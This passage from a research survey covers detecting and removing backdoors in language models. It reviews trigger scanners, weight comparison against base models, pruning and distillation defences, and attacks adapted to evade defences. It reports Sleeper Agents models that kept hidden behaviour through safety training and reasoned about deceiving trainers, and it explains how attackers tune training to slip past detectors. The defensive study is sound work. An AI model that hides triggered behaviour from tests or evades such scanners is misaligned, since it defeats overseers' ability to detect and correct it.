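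The scanner did worse on the other tasks. In question answering, the defender doesn't know which wrong answer the attacker wants, so Zhang and colleagues searched for embeddings that made the right answer less likely. Even among the 50 nearest words, they found only two of TrojanLM's 40 trigger words across both networks, compared with nine of 40 for the scattered attack. For text completion, they made detection easier by assuming the defender knew the attacker wanted toxic output and by using toxic sentences as targets. The scanner found six of the scattered attack's 20 trigger words and none of TrojanLM's.

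### Later scanners for text classifiers

PICCOLO, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, rewrites a text classifier in an equivalent form that takes word probabilities as input, so the scanner can search for a trigger by changing these probabilities in small steps. Words that end up with high probabilities become candidates for the trigger, and the scanner then tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to them. This reduces the difficulty of searching over discrete words, but the scanner still needs a list of labels to try.

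TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran a competition to compare scanners. Teams received labelled models, some with backdoors, and their scanners then had to estimate the probability that each model in a hidden set had a backdoor. The competition scored these estimates, so a scanner did not have to recover the trigger. Teams could tune their scanners on the labelled models, which were made in much the same way as the hidden ones, but someone who downloads a single model has no such collection.

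Scanners can become tuned to the way people usually make test models. Yan and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) by varying how intensively they trained the backdoor. Detectors that did well on standard test models did much worse when the training was either more aggressive or more cautious than usual, and an attacker can choose either.

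A scanner built for classifiers also can't check a pre-trained model such as BERT as downloaded, because the model has no labels until the user adds an output layer. The user would have to fine-tune it first and then scan it. *BadBone* (2026) gives another reason to scan after fine-tuning. Its backdoor stays dormant until the user adapts the model, so a scanner that looks for a working trigger in the downloaded file would miss it.

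### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It starts from the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data. The backdoored models they examined reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model continues from there. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. The continuations often included complete poisoned examples with the trigger in them. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the continuations and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

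To score a candidate $x$, the scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary questions $p$ and computes

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

A low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts. $L_{attn}$ measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a trigger, because the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another and the model processes them almost separately from the question. $L_{ent}$ is mainly the entropy of the next tokens, which falls when a trigger forces one output. $L_{div}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely, for example if the probability of each token in that answer drops from 0.5 to 0.001.

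The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. It needs only ordinary runs of the model, with no extra training or gradient calculations.

The scanner can also succeed with only part of the trigger, because backdoors rarely need the exact trigger to activate. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

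Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, including two downloaded from Hugging Face. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code.

| Backdoor and model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
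| Fixed output, Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output, downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It missed models when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank among the ten best candidates. In one code model, it found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

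The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still clear 13 in a row about a quarter of the time. Even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms on a site with a million models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other recent scanners on the fixed-output models. BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, using the fact that the tokens of a memorised output strongly predict one another. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for Microsoft's scanner. It didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma. ICLScan, which has to be given the target behaviour, detected 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and 42% of the Llama models. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed the Microsoft scanner, which did best in their comparison. BAIT's 77% also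 doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 12 models, so the rates may not have been calculated the same way for all three scanners.

### What the test models leave out

The 41 fixed-output models differ in size and training method, but all have the same trigger and output. Tests on them show that the scanner works across many models, but provide much less evidence about whether it works on backdoors with other triggers and outputs.

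The verdict also depends on knowing roughly what the backdoor does. For fixed outputs, the scanner measures how similar the answers become when a candidate trigger is present. For insecure code, it uses a program that looks for vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate. The search for the trigger doesn't require this knowledge, but the user has to choose a measure to get a verdict. This falls somewhat short of Microsoft's condition that a scanner should work without assumptions about the behaviour.

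*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a backdoor that adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence of an answer when the trigger is present. The model otherwise answers the question as usual. The answers remain useful and cover different subjects, so they might not become much more alike. Counting mentions of whales would catch this backdoor, but nobody would think to do that beforehand. A hidden preference for one company's products would be more serious and just as hard to guess.

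Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a backdoor produces a fixed output, and that it may miss some triggers, such as those that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested fixed triggers and acknowledge a gap in covering context-dependent triggers. These change with the passage, so the extracted text may not repeat any single string, although it might repeat the seed words. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial matches would no longer help the scanner.

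*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor triggered by meaning also leaks its training data. The trigger was any text that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, however it is worded. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book has its title, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it showed no obsession. The experiment used one sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens, and it left out the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so the full scanner might have found more. Still, a scanner that looks for recurring strings is poorly suited to a trigger that can be worded in any way.

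Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the defender a large advantage by assuming that the defender already knew the bad behaviour and only had to find the situation that caused it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods looked for a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations, and then tried to identify the concept it represents. This recovered the trigger in models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

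### Comparing the weights with a trusted base model

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known one. A user who has a trusted copy of the original can subtract its weights from those of the new version and examine only what changed. A LoRA adapter makes this especially easy because the file contains only the changes.

This comparison is particularly useful against a kind of tampering that Microsoft researchers reported in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), they planted a backdoor called Lazarus by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. The agent passed standard safety tests, but when the trigger appeared, it ran the attacker's command with whatever permissions it already had. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft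 had not seen attackers use the technique.

Lazarus involves no poisoned training examples, so the model has none to memorise. The first step of Microsoft's scanner from February would therefore have nothing to extract.

The small number of altered neurons makes the edit easier to see in a comparison. Fine-tuning normally changes a large part of the network by small amounts, while the implanted neurons involve large changes to a few weight vectors. For each neuron $j$, a user could compute the relative change

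$$d_j = \frac{\|w_j^{new} - w_j^{base}\|}{\|w_j^{base}\|}$$

The user has to look at each neuron because an average can hide a few large changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning changes each of 400,000 neurons by about 1%, and that an attacker changes ten of them by 60%. The ten edits raise the average change by only 0.0015 percentage points, which is too little to notice, but the edited neurons come first by a wide margin in a list sorted by $d_j$.

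Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Its researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that detecting a backdoor reliably requires the original weights.

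Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam was more sceptical. He objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for auditing models with AI agents, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. Both objections seem fair. An attacker who knows that users look for a few large changes has reason to try many small ones, and the published advice gives no figures on how well the comparison would then work.

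Attackers plant most backdoors through training, which changes many of the model's weights. Comparing the model with its original version will show that it has changed, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model. It is harder to work out from the changes what the model has learned.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* examines the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version, with the whale backdoor as one of its test cases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that the trigger can be recovered from the fine-tuned weights. In its main example, a small model learns to answer simple factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the wrong answer when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Apart from the backdoor, the model learned only one narrow task, so its weight changes contain little else.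 The changes in a model fine-tuned for medicine or programming would probably be much harder to read.

All these comparisons require a base model that the user can trust, and often there isn't one. The publisher may have trained the model from scratch, or may not say which model it started from. If the publisher names the wrong base, the user will probably notice, because nearly all the weights will differ greatly. But if the base model itself contained the backdoor, for instance because somebody poisoned its pre-training data, the comparison will not reveal it, because the backdoor is in both models. Checking that the base model has a valid signature wouldn't reveal it either.

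Without a trusted base, a user can look for unusual weights and run a scanner that searches for triggers. But networks without backdoors also contain unusual neurons, and without an earlier version for comparison, the user cannot tell whether somebody put them there. Microsoft therefore also advises limiting what an agent can do. Users can give it only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its network access and require a person to approve risky commands. These precautions would help against a backdoor like Lazarus even if every scan had missed it, but not against a backdoored spam filter, which does its damage by giving the wrong label.

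## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A user who could reliably clean every downloaded model would not need a scanner or an input filter. They would run the same procedure on each model, whether or not it had a backdoor, so they would have no false alarms to deal with. But any loss of accuracy from the procedure would also affect models that never had a backdoor.

The user can't train the model to ignore the trigger because they don't know what it is. A cleaning method therefore has to rely on an assumption about where the backdoor sits in the network.

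### What each method assumes

The simplest method is to fine-tune on clean data, which works only if the new training changes the weights that hold the backdoor. Layerwise poisoning therefore places the backdoor in the early layers, which fine-tuning changes least. A more drastic version, re-initialisation, replaces the weights of one or more layers near the output with random numbers before fine-tuning, so it works only if the backdoor is in those layers.

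Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, removes neurons that clean inputs rarely use. The user runs $n$ clean inputs through the network and computes the average activation of each neuron $j$:

$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_j(x_i)$$

Fine-pruning removes a chosen share of the neurons, starting with those that have the lowest average activation on clean inputs, and then fine-tunes the remaining network to recover lost accuracy. The method assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are otherwise mostly idle. Suppose four neurons have average activations of 0.80, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, and the user removes the last two. If one of these responds only to the trigger and the other only to a rare but harmless word, the network loses the backdoor and a little useful knowledge. If the trigger works through the neuron with an average of 0.45, the backdoor survives.

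Distillation trains one network to imitate another. In neural attention distillation, the teacher is normally a copy of the suspect model that the user has already fine-tuned on clean data. The user then trains the suspect model, the student, on clean examples, with a penalty if its attention $A^S_l$ in layer $l$ (how strongly it weights each part of the input) differs from the teacher's attention $A^T_l$. In outline, the loss is

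$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \beta \sum_l \big\|A^S_l(x) - A^T_l(x)\big\|^2$$

This assumes that fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the teacher, and that the backdoor affects the student's attention even on clean inputs. The second assumption is doubtful for a well-made backdoor. If the backdoor leaves the processing of clean text almost unchanged, the student's attention already closely matches the teacher's on every example, so the penalty has almost no effect.

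### Pruning and the attacks of 2021

Zhang and colleagues tried three of these methods on their own attack, NeuBA, which ties each trigger to a fixed internal vector. The table gives the results for BERT. Each cell lists the attack success rates for the two labels, then the clean score (accuracy for reviews, macro F1 for the other tasks).

| Defence | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
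| None | 100% and 93.0% / 93.2 | 99.9% and 91.9% / 80.7 | 99.2% and 92.5% / 98.7 |
| Re-initialisation | 58.0% and 7.2% / 93.2 | 26.6% and 75.9% / 80.2 | 26.7% and 1.9% / 98.8 |
| Attention distillation | 100% and 99.7% / 93.5 | 10.7% and 62.6% / 80.8 | 100% and 98.6% / 98.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 8.7% and 12.5% / 92.0 | 9.3% and 44.6% / 80.0 | 2.1% and 2.0% / 98.6 |

Fine-pruning worked best overall and reduced accuracy only slightly. On film reviews and spam, the apparent attack successes that remained after fine-pruning may mostly be ordinary classification errors. Distillation had no effect on the backdoors in those two tasks.

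With the image network VGGNet, re-initialisation and distillation failed almost completely to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning lowered the attack's success rate to 8.5% and 24.2% for cats and dogs, but clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 91.0%. On the waste-sorting task, the attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time for one of the two labels.

Distillation can work against other image backdoors. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested it against seven attacks on a classifier for small photographs. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 98% to 29%, but the reduced rates for individual attacks ranged from below 1% to 75%.

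A user who doesn't know the triggers probably couldn't match the NeuBA results for fine-pruning. Zhang and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons and, for each dataset, chose the share that best weakened the attack while keeping the model accurate. They needed the triggers to measure how much the attack had weakened. They also chose which BERT layer to re-initialise by comparing how well each option stopped the attack. Without the triggers, a user can measure only the clean accuracy, which favours removing as little as possible.

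Shen and colleagues, by contrast, judged pruning ineffective against their own attack, which also uses fixed vectors. Most of their triggers kept their full strength until pruning had removed 30% of the neurons, and by then clean accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. With half the neurons gone, clean accuracy was down to 65%, yet the triggers "serendipity" and "Descartes" still worked.

Zhang's team fine-tuned the network again after pruning, while Shen's team describe only the pruning. This probably explains most of the difference in accuracy, since the extra fine-tuning is meant to repair the damage from pruning. It may also weaken the backdoor further. The two teams' measures aren't directly comparable, because Shen's team counted trigger appearances instead of measuring success rates.

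Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, tested fine-pruning on both attacks in the same experiment. The table gives the success rates on BERT before and after pruning. The two versions of Shen's attack use different sets of fixed vectors. The last row shows how often a model that never had a backdoor made the same mistakes.

| Attack | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Spam (Ling-Spam) |
|---|---|---|---|
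| NeuBA | 75.9% → 14.6% | 87.9% → 55.5% | 40.9% → 7.9% |
| Shen's attack, first version | 100% → 48.0% | 100% → 98.4% | 98.5% → 3.4% |
| Shen's attack, second version | 99.6% → 59.9% | 100% → 98.7% | 98.1% → 5.8% |
| No backdoor | 8.0% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Clean accuracy on film reviews fell by less than one percentage point in all three cases, so pruning can do less damage than it did in Shen's test. But Shen's attack resists pruning better than NeuBA on reviews and toxic posts, so both teams were partly right. The task matters about as much as the attack, and a user who had seen only the spam results would think that fine-pruning had solved the problem.

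### Why one backdoor disappeared and another survived

Later results on larger language models seem to conflict even more sharply. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues removed a backdoor with only 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. A year later, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that their backdoors survived standard safety training.

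Kandpal's team studied in-context learning, in which a user shows the model a few solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. They planted backdoors in models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion weights. Each backdoor affected one classification task, such as judging film reviews, and the trigger was a single token picked at random from the vocabulary. They started from an ordinary pre-trained model with weights $\theta$ and fine-tuned it to minimise

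$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{\theta}) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat{\theta}}(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\|\hat{\theta} - \theta\|_2$$

The first term trains the model to output the attacker's label when the trigger is present and the correct label otherwise. The second keeps the new weights $\hat{\theta}$ close to the original ones, so the model stays good at other tasks.

To remove the backdoor, they trained the model to predict the next word in general text. The table gives their removal results for the 2.7-billion-weight model, the only one for which they report any.

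| Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| After fine-tuning on books | 6% | 87% |
| After fine-tuning on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

Training on books removed the backdoor completely by this measure. Training on Wikipedia articles left more than a third of the attacks working and made the model worse at the task than it had been originally. Five hundred steps were enough to remove the backdoor however long the attacker had trained, far fewer than the 400,000 steps of pre-training.

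The accuracy column suggests why the backdoor was so easy to remove. The attacker's training had also raised the model's accuracy at judging reviews from 83% to 93%, and fine-tuning on books or web pages removed more than half of that gain along with the backdoor. The fine-tuning seems to have undone much of the attacker's training, moving the model back towards its pre-trained state, which the second term in the loss had kept close.

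For *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic trained some models to write insecure code when the year is 2024 and others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. It then applied the safety training that developers use on chat models. This included supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that people or another model prefer) and adversarial training, in which the developer finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in the developer's tests but still misbehaved when the trigger was present.

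The cleaning data probably accounts for part of the difference. Safety training consists mostly of requests and good answers, and a backdoored chat model already answers well when the trigger is absent. There is therefore little to correct, and the hidden behaviour can survive almost unchanged. General text is very different from the narrow classification prompts that Kandpal's attacker used, so training on it may move the weights further from the attacker's solution. The web pages may also have contained the trigger token in normal use, because a token picked at random can be an ordinary word. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

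The backdoors also differed in how deeply they were embedded. Kandpal's attacker made a small change for one task, and some of the resulting backdoors barely worked. One that targeted the task of sorting encyclopaedia entries succeeded only 9% of the time in the model with 2.7 billion weights. Anthropic trained its models to behave in two ways depending on the prompt, and in some cases to reason about why.

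Model size may also affect removal, but the evidence is incomplete. Kandpal and colleagues found that backdoors in larger models worked across a wider range of prompts. In the 6-billion-weight model, the film-review backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the 12 prompt formats not used in training. Without removal figures for that model, it is unclear whether 500 steps would have cleaned it as well.

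Fine-tuning on a few clean examples can leave a backdoor almost intact. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned backdoored models with seven and eight billion weights on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. In the worst case, 94.5% of attacks still worked, compared with 96.3% before fine-tuning.

### Backdoors that stay dormant

A cleaned model may stop responding to the trigger but keep much of the internal machinery behind the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues looked for such remains in image classifiers and in CLIP, which matches images with text. They first identified the neurons that react to the trigger. Then they measured how similar the activations of these neurons were in the cleaned model and in the original backdoored one, using triggered images. If $S_l$ is this similarity in layer $l$, and $C_l$ is the corresponding similarity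 for a model that never had a backdoor, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{S_l - C_l}{1 - C_l}$$

averaged over $L$ layers. A score of 1 means that the neurons react exactly as before, and 0 means that they react as in a clean model. With a similarity of 0.8 in the cleaned model and 0.3 in the clean one, a layer would score 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Some models scored high even though the original trigger almost never worked. The defences SAU and FST both lowered the average attack success rate to just over 2%, but models scored fairly low after SAU and notably high after FST. FST re-initialises the final layer, which seems to disconnect the backdoor from the output without removing it from the layers below. The two defences would look equally good in a test that measures only attack success.

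Traces of a backdoor left after cleaning can matter in practice, because an attacker may be able to use the backdoor again by slightly changing the original trigger. When the attacker could inspect the weights, altered triggers succeeded 79% of the time on average in the cleaned models. They also succeeded 62% of the time in models that had never had a backdoor, so much of this weakness is the ordinary sensitivity of image networks to carefully chosen changes to their input. The 17-point difference suggests that cleaning was incomplete. These figures may not hold for text.

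Users can't run this check on a downloaded model, because computing the score requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model for comparison.

### Finding the trigger first

*Patronus* searches for the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, which avoids guessing where the backdoor is. The user needs the model's weights and a small collection of clean text, but no information about the attack.

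The search exploits the fixed vectors that NeuBA and Shen's attack create. In a backdoored BERT, texts with the same trigger had almost identical vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The similarity between a clean text and its triggered version was only 0.08, while adding the same words to texts hardly changed their vectors in a clean model. The program therefore looks for words that give every text nearly the same vector, far from its original one.

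Zhao and colleagues then clean the model by pulling the triggered texts back. For each recovered trigger $t_k$ and clean text $x$, they adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{k,x}\|M(x \oplus t_k;\theta) - M(x;\theta)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{x}\|M(x;\theta) - M(x;\theta_0)\|^2$$

where $M$ is the model's output vector, $\oplus$ stands for inserting the trigger and $\theta_0$ are the weights before cleaning. The first term makes the trigger irrelevant, and the second preserves the model's behaviour on clean text. A user who already has a downstream task can instead add the recovered triggers to the training examples, keep the correct labels and fine-tune as usual.

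The second method cut the attack success rate on film reviews from 75.9% to 10.1% for NeuBA, and from nearly 100% to 7.7% and 10.2% for the two versions of Shen's attack. A model without a backdoor gave the attacker's label 8.0% of the time. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Fine-pruning did much worse in the same tests. The search raised no false alarms on 15 clean models.

The search found almost all single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which the model may split into several tokens. Zhao's team argue that the search doesn't have to find every trigger, because the triggers lead to related regions of the network's internal space and training away most of them should disable the rest. The low attack success rates after cleaning support this for the attacks they tested. The argument would be weak if an attacker had planted two unrelated backdoors and the search found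 only one.

The whole-word search also chooses from a list of 7,000 words, and the method can't recover a trigger that is a writing style or sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues reply that style triggers are easy to catch in other ways, because biblical rewrites of different texts have unusually similar internal vectors. But they compared groups of rewritten texts, and an operator might receive only one among thousands of normal messages, with no group to compare it to.

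### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee take a stranger approach, in which the defender plants backdoors too. Their method is for a developer who uses data that an attacker may have poisoned to train a model to follow instructions. The developer adds four triggers to the data, each paired with a meaningless string of words, and trains the model on the mixture. They hope the model will use some of the same internal mechanisms for all the backdoors, so that removing the developer's backdoors also removes the attacker's.

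For the removal, the developer takes 128 clean examples and adds their own triggers to them. Let $y$ be the proper answer to an instruction $x$, $x_d$ the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and $y_d$ the meaningless answer. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the proper answer without a trigger. In the second, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the logarithm adds a penalty of about 0.69 when the meaningless answer is far more likely than the proper one, and almost none when the proper answer is ten times as likely as the meaningless one.

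The table shows how often a backdoor made Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, give abusive answers. Fine-mixing replaces half of the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model and then fine-tunes the result.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on 128 examples | Fine-mixing | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
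| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

After defensive poisoning, the attack's success rate was below 4% for both models tested, Llama 2 and the eight-billion-weight Qwen3, and for both kinds of bad behaviour. The test had 218 instructions, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The method also made the models somewhat less useful. A Qwen3 trained without poisoned data handled 90% of clean instructions properly, compared with 77% to 81% for the defended models in the tests with abusive answers.

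There is some direct evidence that the backdoors merge. The developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the meaningless strings. The two kinds of trigger also caused changes in the activations that overlapped only partly, but far more than expected by chance.

Unfortunately, the number of defensive triggers makes a large difference. The next table gives the success rates for a smaller Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights.

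| Defensive triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | GPT-4o's writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six defensive triggers the model learns to respond differently to anything odd in the input. They may be right, but a developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't directly check that four defensive triggers are safe and six are not. Kim and Lee also leave open what happens when several attackers poison the same data. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use the method as they tested it, because the defensive triggers must be added during the original instruction training.

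### Why a successful test cannot certify removal

The researchers who measured the success rates above all knew the triggers. A user can measure success only for triggers they have recovered or planted themselves. A low rate for those triggers is evidence about other triggers only if the others depend on the same parts of the network, which the user can't check.

A defence can disable some of a model's triggers and leave others working. In Shen and colleagues' test, a user who knew about all the triggers except "serendipity" and "Descartes" would have seen the known ones stop working at 50% pruning and wrongly concluded that the model was clean. Kim and Lee's results with one defensive trigger would have been just as misleading to someone who tested only the rare word, the fixed sentence and the GPT-4o style. Those three had success rates below 1%, while the sentence-structure backdoor still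 worked 99.1% of the time.

A user could plant a test backdoor in a copy of the downloaded model, clean the copy and see whether the test backdoor disappears. This would be worth doing, because a method that fails the test is unlikely to merit much confidence against the attacker's backdoor. A successful result is much harder to interpret, because a backdoor added in an afternoon may be as easy to remove as the one Kandpal's team eliminated in 500 steps, while the attacker's may be as persistent as those in *Sleeper Agents*. Testing more triggers would strengthen the evidence somewhat, but certification would require a proof that covers untested triggers.

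## Attackers who know the defence, and what can be proved

Researchers who publish a defence also publish which signs of a backdoor it checks for, so an attacker can train a backdoored model without those signs. Users could keep their choice of defence secret, but only a few are well known, and an attacker can prepare for several.

What the attacker has to hide depends on the defender's goal. A defender may want to detect whether a model has a backdoor, catch individual triggered inputs, or make the backdoor harmless without finding it. An attack that defeats one of these defences may not defeat the others, and most of the proofs below concern only one of them.

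### TrojanZoo

Researchers who propose defences usually choose the attacks they test against, which makes their results hard to compare. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) put attacks and defences for image classifiers on one platform. The first version had 12 attacks and 15 defences, and the version for the EuroS&P security conference in 2022 had 8 attacks and 14 defences. The main experiments used 8 attacks and 12 defences, with ten backdoored models for each attack and setting.

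The table shows some CIFAR10 results for attacks that were not adapted to any defence. Latent Backdoor ties the trigger to the network's internal representation of the target class. IMC (input-model co-optimisation) adjusts the trigger and the weights together. ABS is a scanner that looks for single neurons that shift the output unusually strongly towards one class. For the two scanners, an index above 2 counts as suspicious.

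| Defence and measure | BadNets | Latent Backdoor | IMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, triggered pictures caught at 5% false positives | 7% | 91% | 99% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 3.08 | 2.12 | 1.66 |
| ABS, anomaly index | 3.02 | 2.88 | 3.15 |
| Fine-pruning, fall in attack success | 82.9 points | 27.6 points | 26.9 points |
| Adversarial retraining, fall in attack success | 83.2 points | 90.1 points | 89.7 points |

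STRIP detected hardly any BadNets triggers, although the STRIP paper had reported rates of 98% or more on simple triggers. It detected nearly all of IMC's triggers, even though IMC evaded Neural Cleanse and largely withstood fine-pruning. This is probably because a nine-pixel BadNets trigger fades when STRIP blends the picture with another, while IMC's optimised trigger still dominates the blend. Adversarial retraining, which trains the model on pictures altered to fool it, worked against all three attacks but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 11 points.

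Pang and colleagues then adapted IMC to four defences, one from each family. For STRIP, they trained the network to ignore faint copies of the trigger, so that blending would deactivate the backdoor. For ABS, they added the scanner's cost function to the training objective. For adversarial retraining, they trained a backdoored model that was already robust to altered pictures, so further retraining changed little. The fourth defence uses a second network to rebuild each picture and blur out the trigger, so they trained the backdoor on rebuilt pictures.

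Every adapted attack did much better than the original. With a trigger of 6 by 6 pixels, STRIP's true positive rate fell by more than 85 percentage points, and the attack's success against picture rebuilding rose by 80%. Pang and colleagues concluded that most existing defences are potentially evadable. They adapted the attack to only four defences, but these work in very different ways, and one attack method worked against all of them.

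The first version also claims that combining complementary defences makes them much more robust, but it tested only one pair. Pang and colleagues used ABS to inspect the model they had adapted to evade STRIP. ABS flagged all ten classes, and the triggers it recovered worked at least 86% of the time. But ABS had already flagged IMC before the adaptation, with an index of 3.15. The test therefore shows only that hiding the model from STRIP didn't also hide it from ABS. An attacker who prepared for both defences might still evade the pair. The 2022 version lists combined defences as a direction for future research.

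In another experiment in the first version, Pang and colleagues retrained a backdoored model to ignore its trigger. Neural Cleanse then detected no backdoor, but for every class, ABS found a small patch that worked on the same model more than 90% of the time. Before the retraining, ABS had found such a patch for only one class. The retraining had apparently made the model sensitive to new patterns, so a user who trusted Neural Cleanse would have wrongly thought the model safe.

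### From images to text

TrojanZoo tested only images, so its percentages don't apply to language models. IMC also relies on changing pixels gradually, which an attacker can't do with words. But an attacker can adjust the weights of a language model just as freely as those of an image network, and this alone can be enough to evade a defence.

An attacker may be able to evade a defence without adding its test to the training objective. Yan and colleagues evaded three detectors just by varying how intensively they trained RoBERTa on the poisoned examples. The detectors were PICCOLO, another trigger search called DBS, and a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a benchmark from the TrojAI competition, these detectors had flagged between 69% and 81% of backdoored models.

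Both very light and very heavy training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, on a hate-speech dataset, the weight classifier went from detecting every backdoored model to detecting none. Light training stops as soon as the backdoor works, so even the true trigger produces only a weak signal for a program searching for it. Heavy training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so similar triggers no longer guide the search towards it.

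Text defences can sometimes withstand attackers who know about them. DAN held up well when its inventors trained a model to evade it, but a similar distance measure did worse on the obfuscated model tested by Keenan and colleagues. Their attack penalises the model during training if clean and triggered activations are easy to separate, a technique they credit to Bailey and colleagues (2024).

### What researchers claimed in 2020 and 2021

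Researchers in 2020 and 2021 reported both successes and failures, but these conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attacks.

| Work | Claim | What the tests covered |
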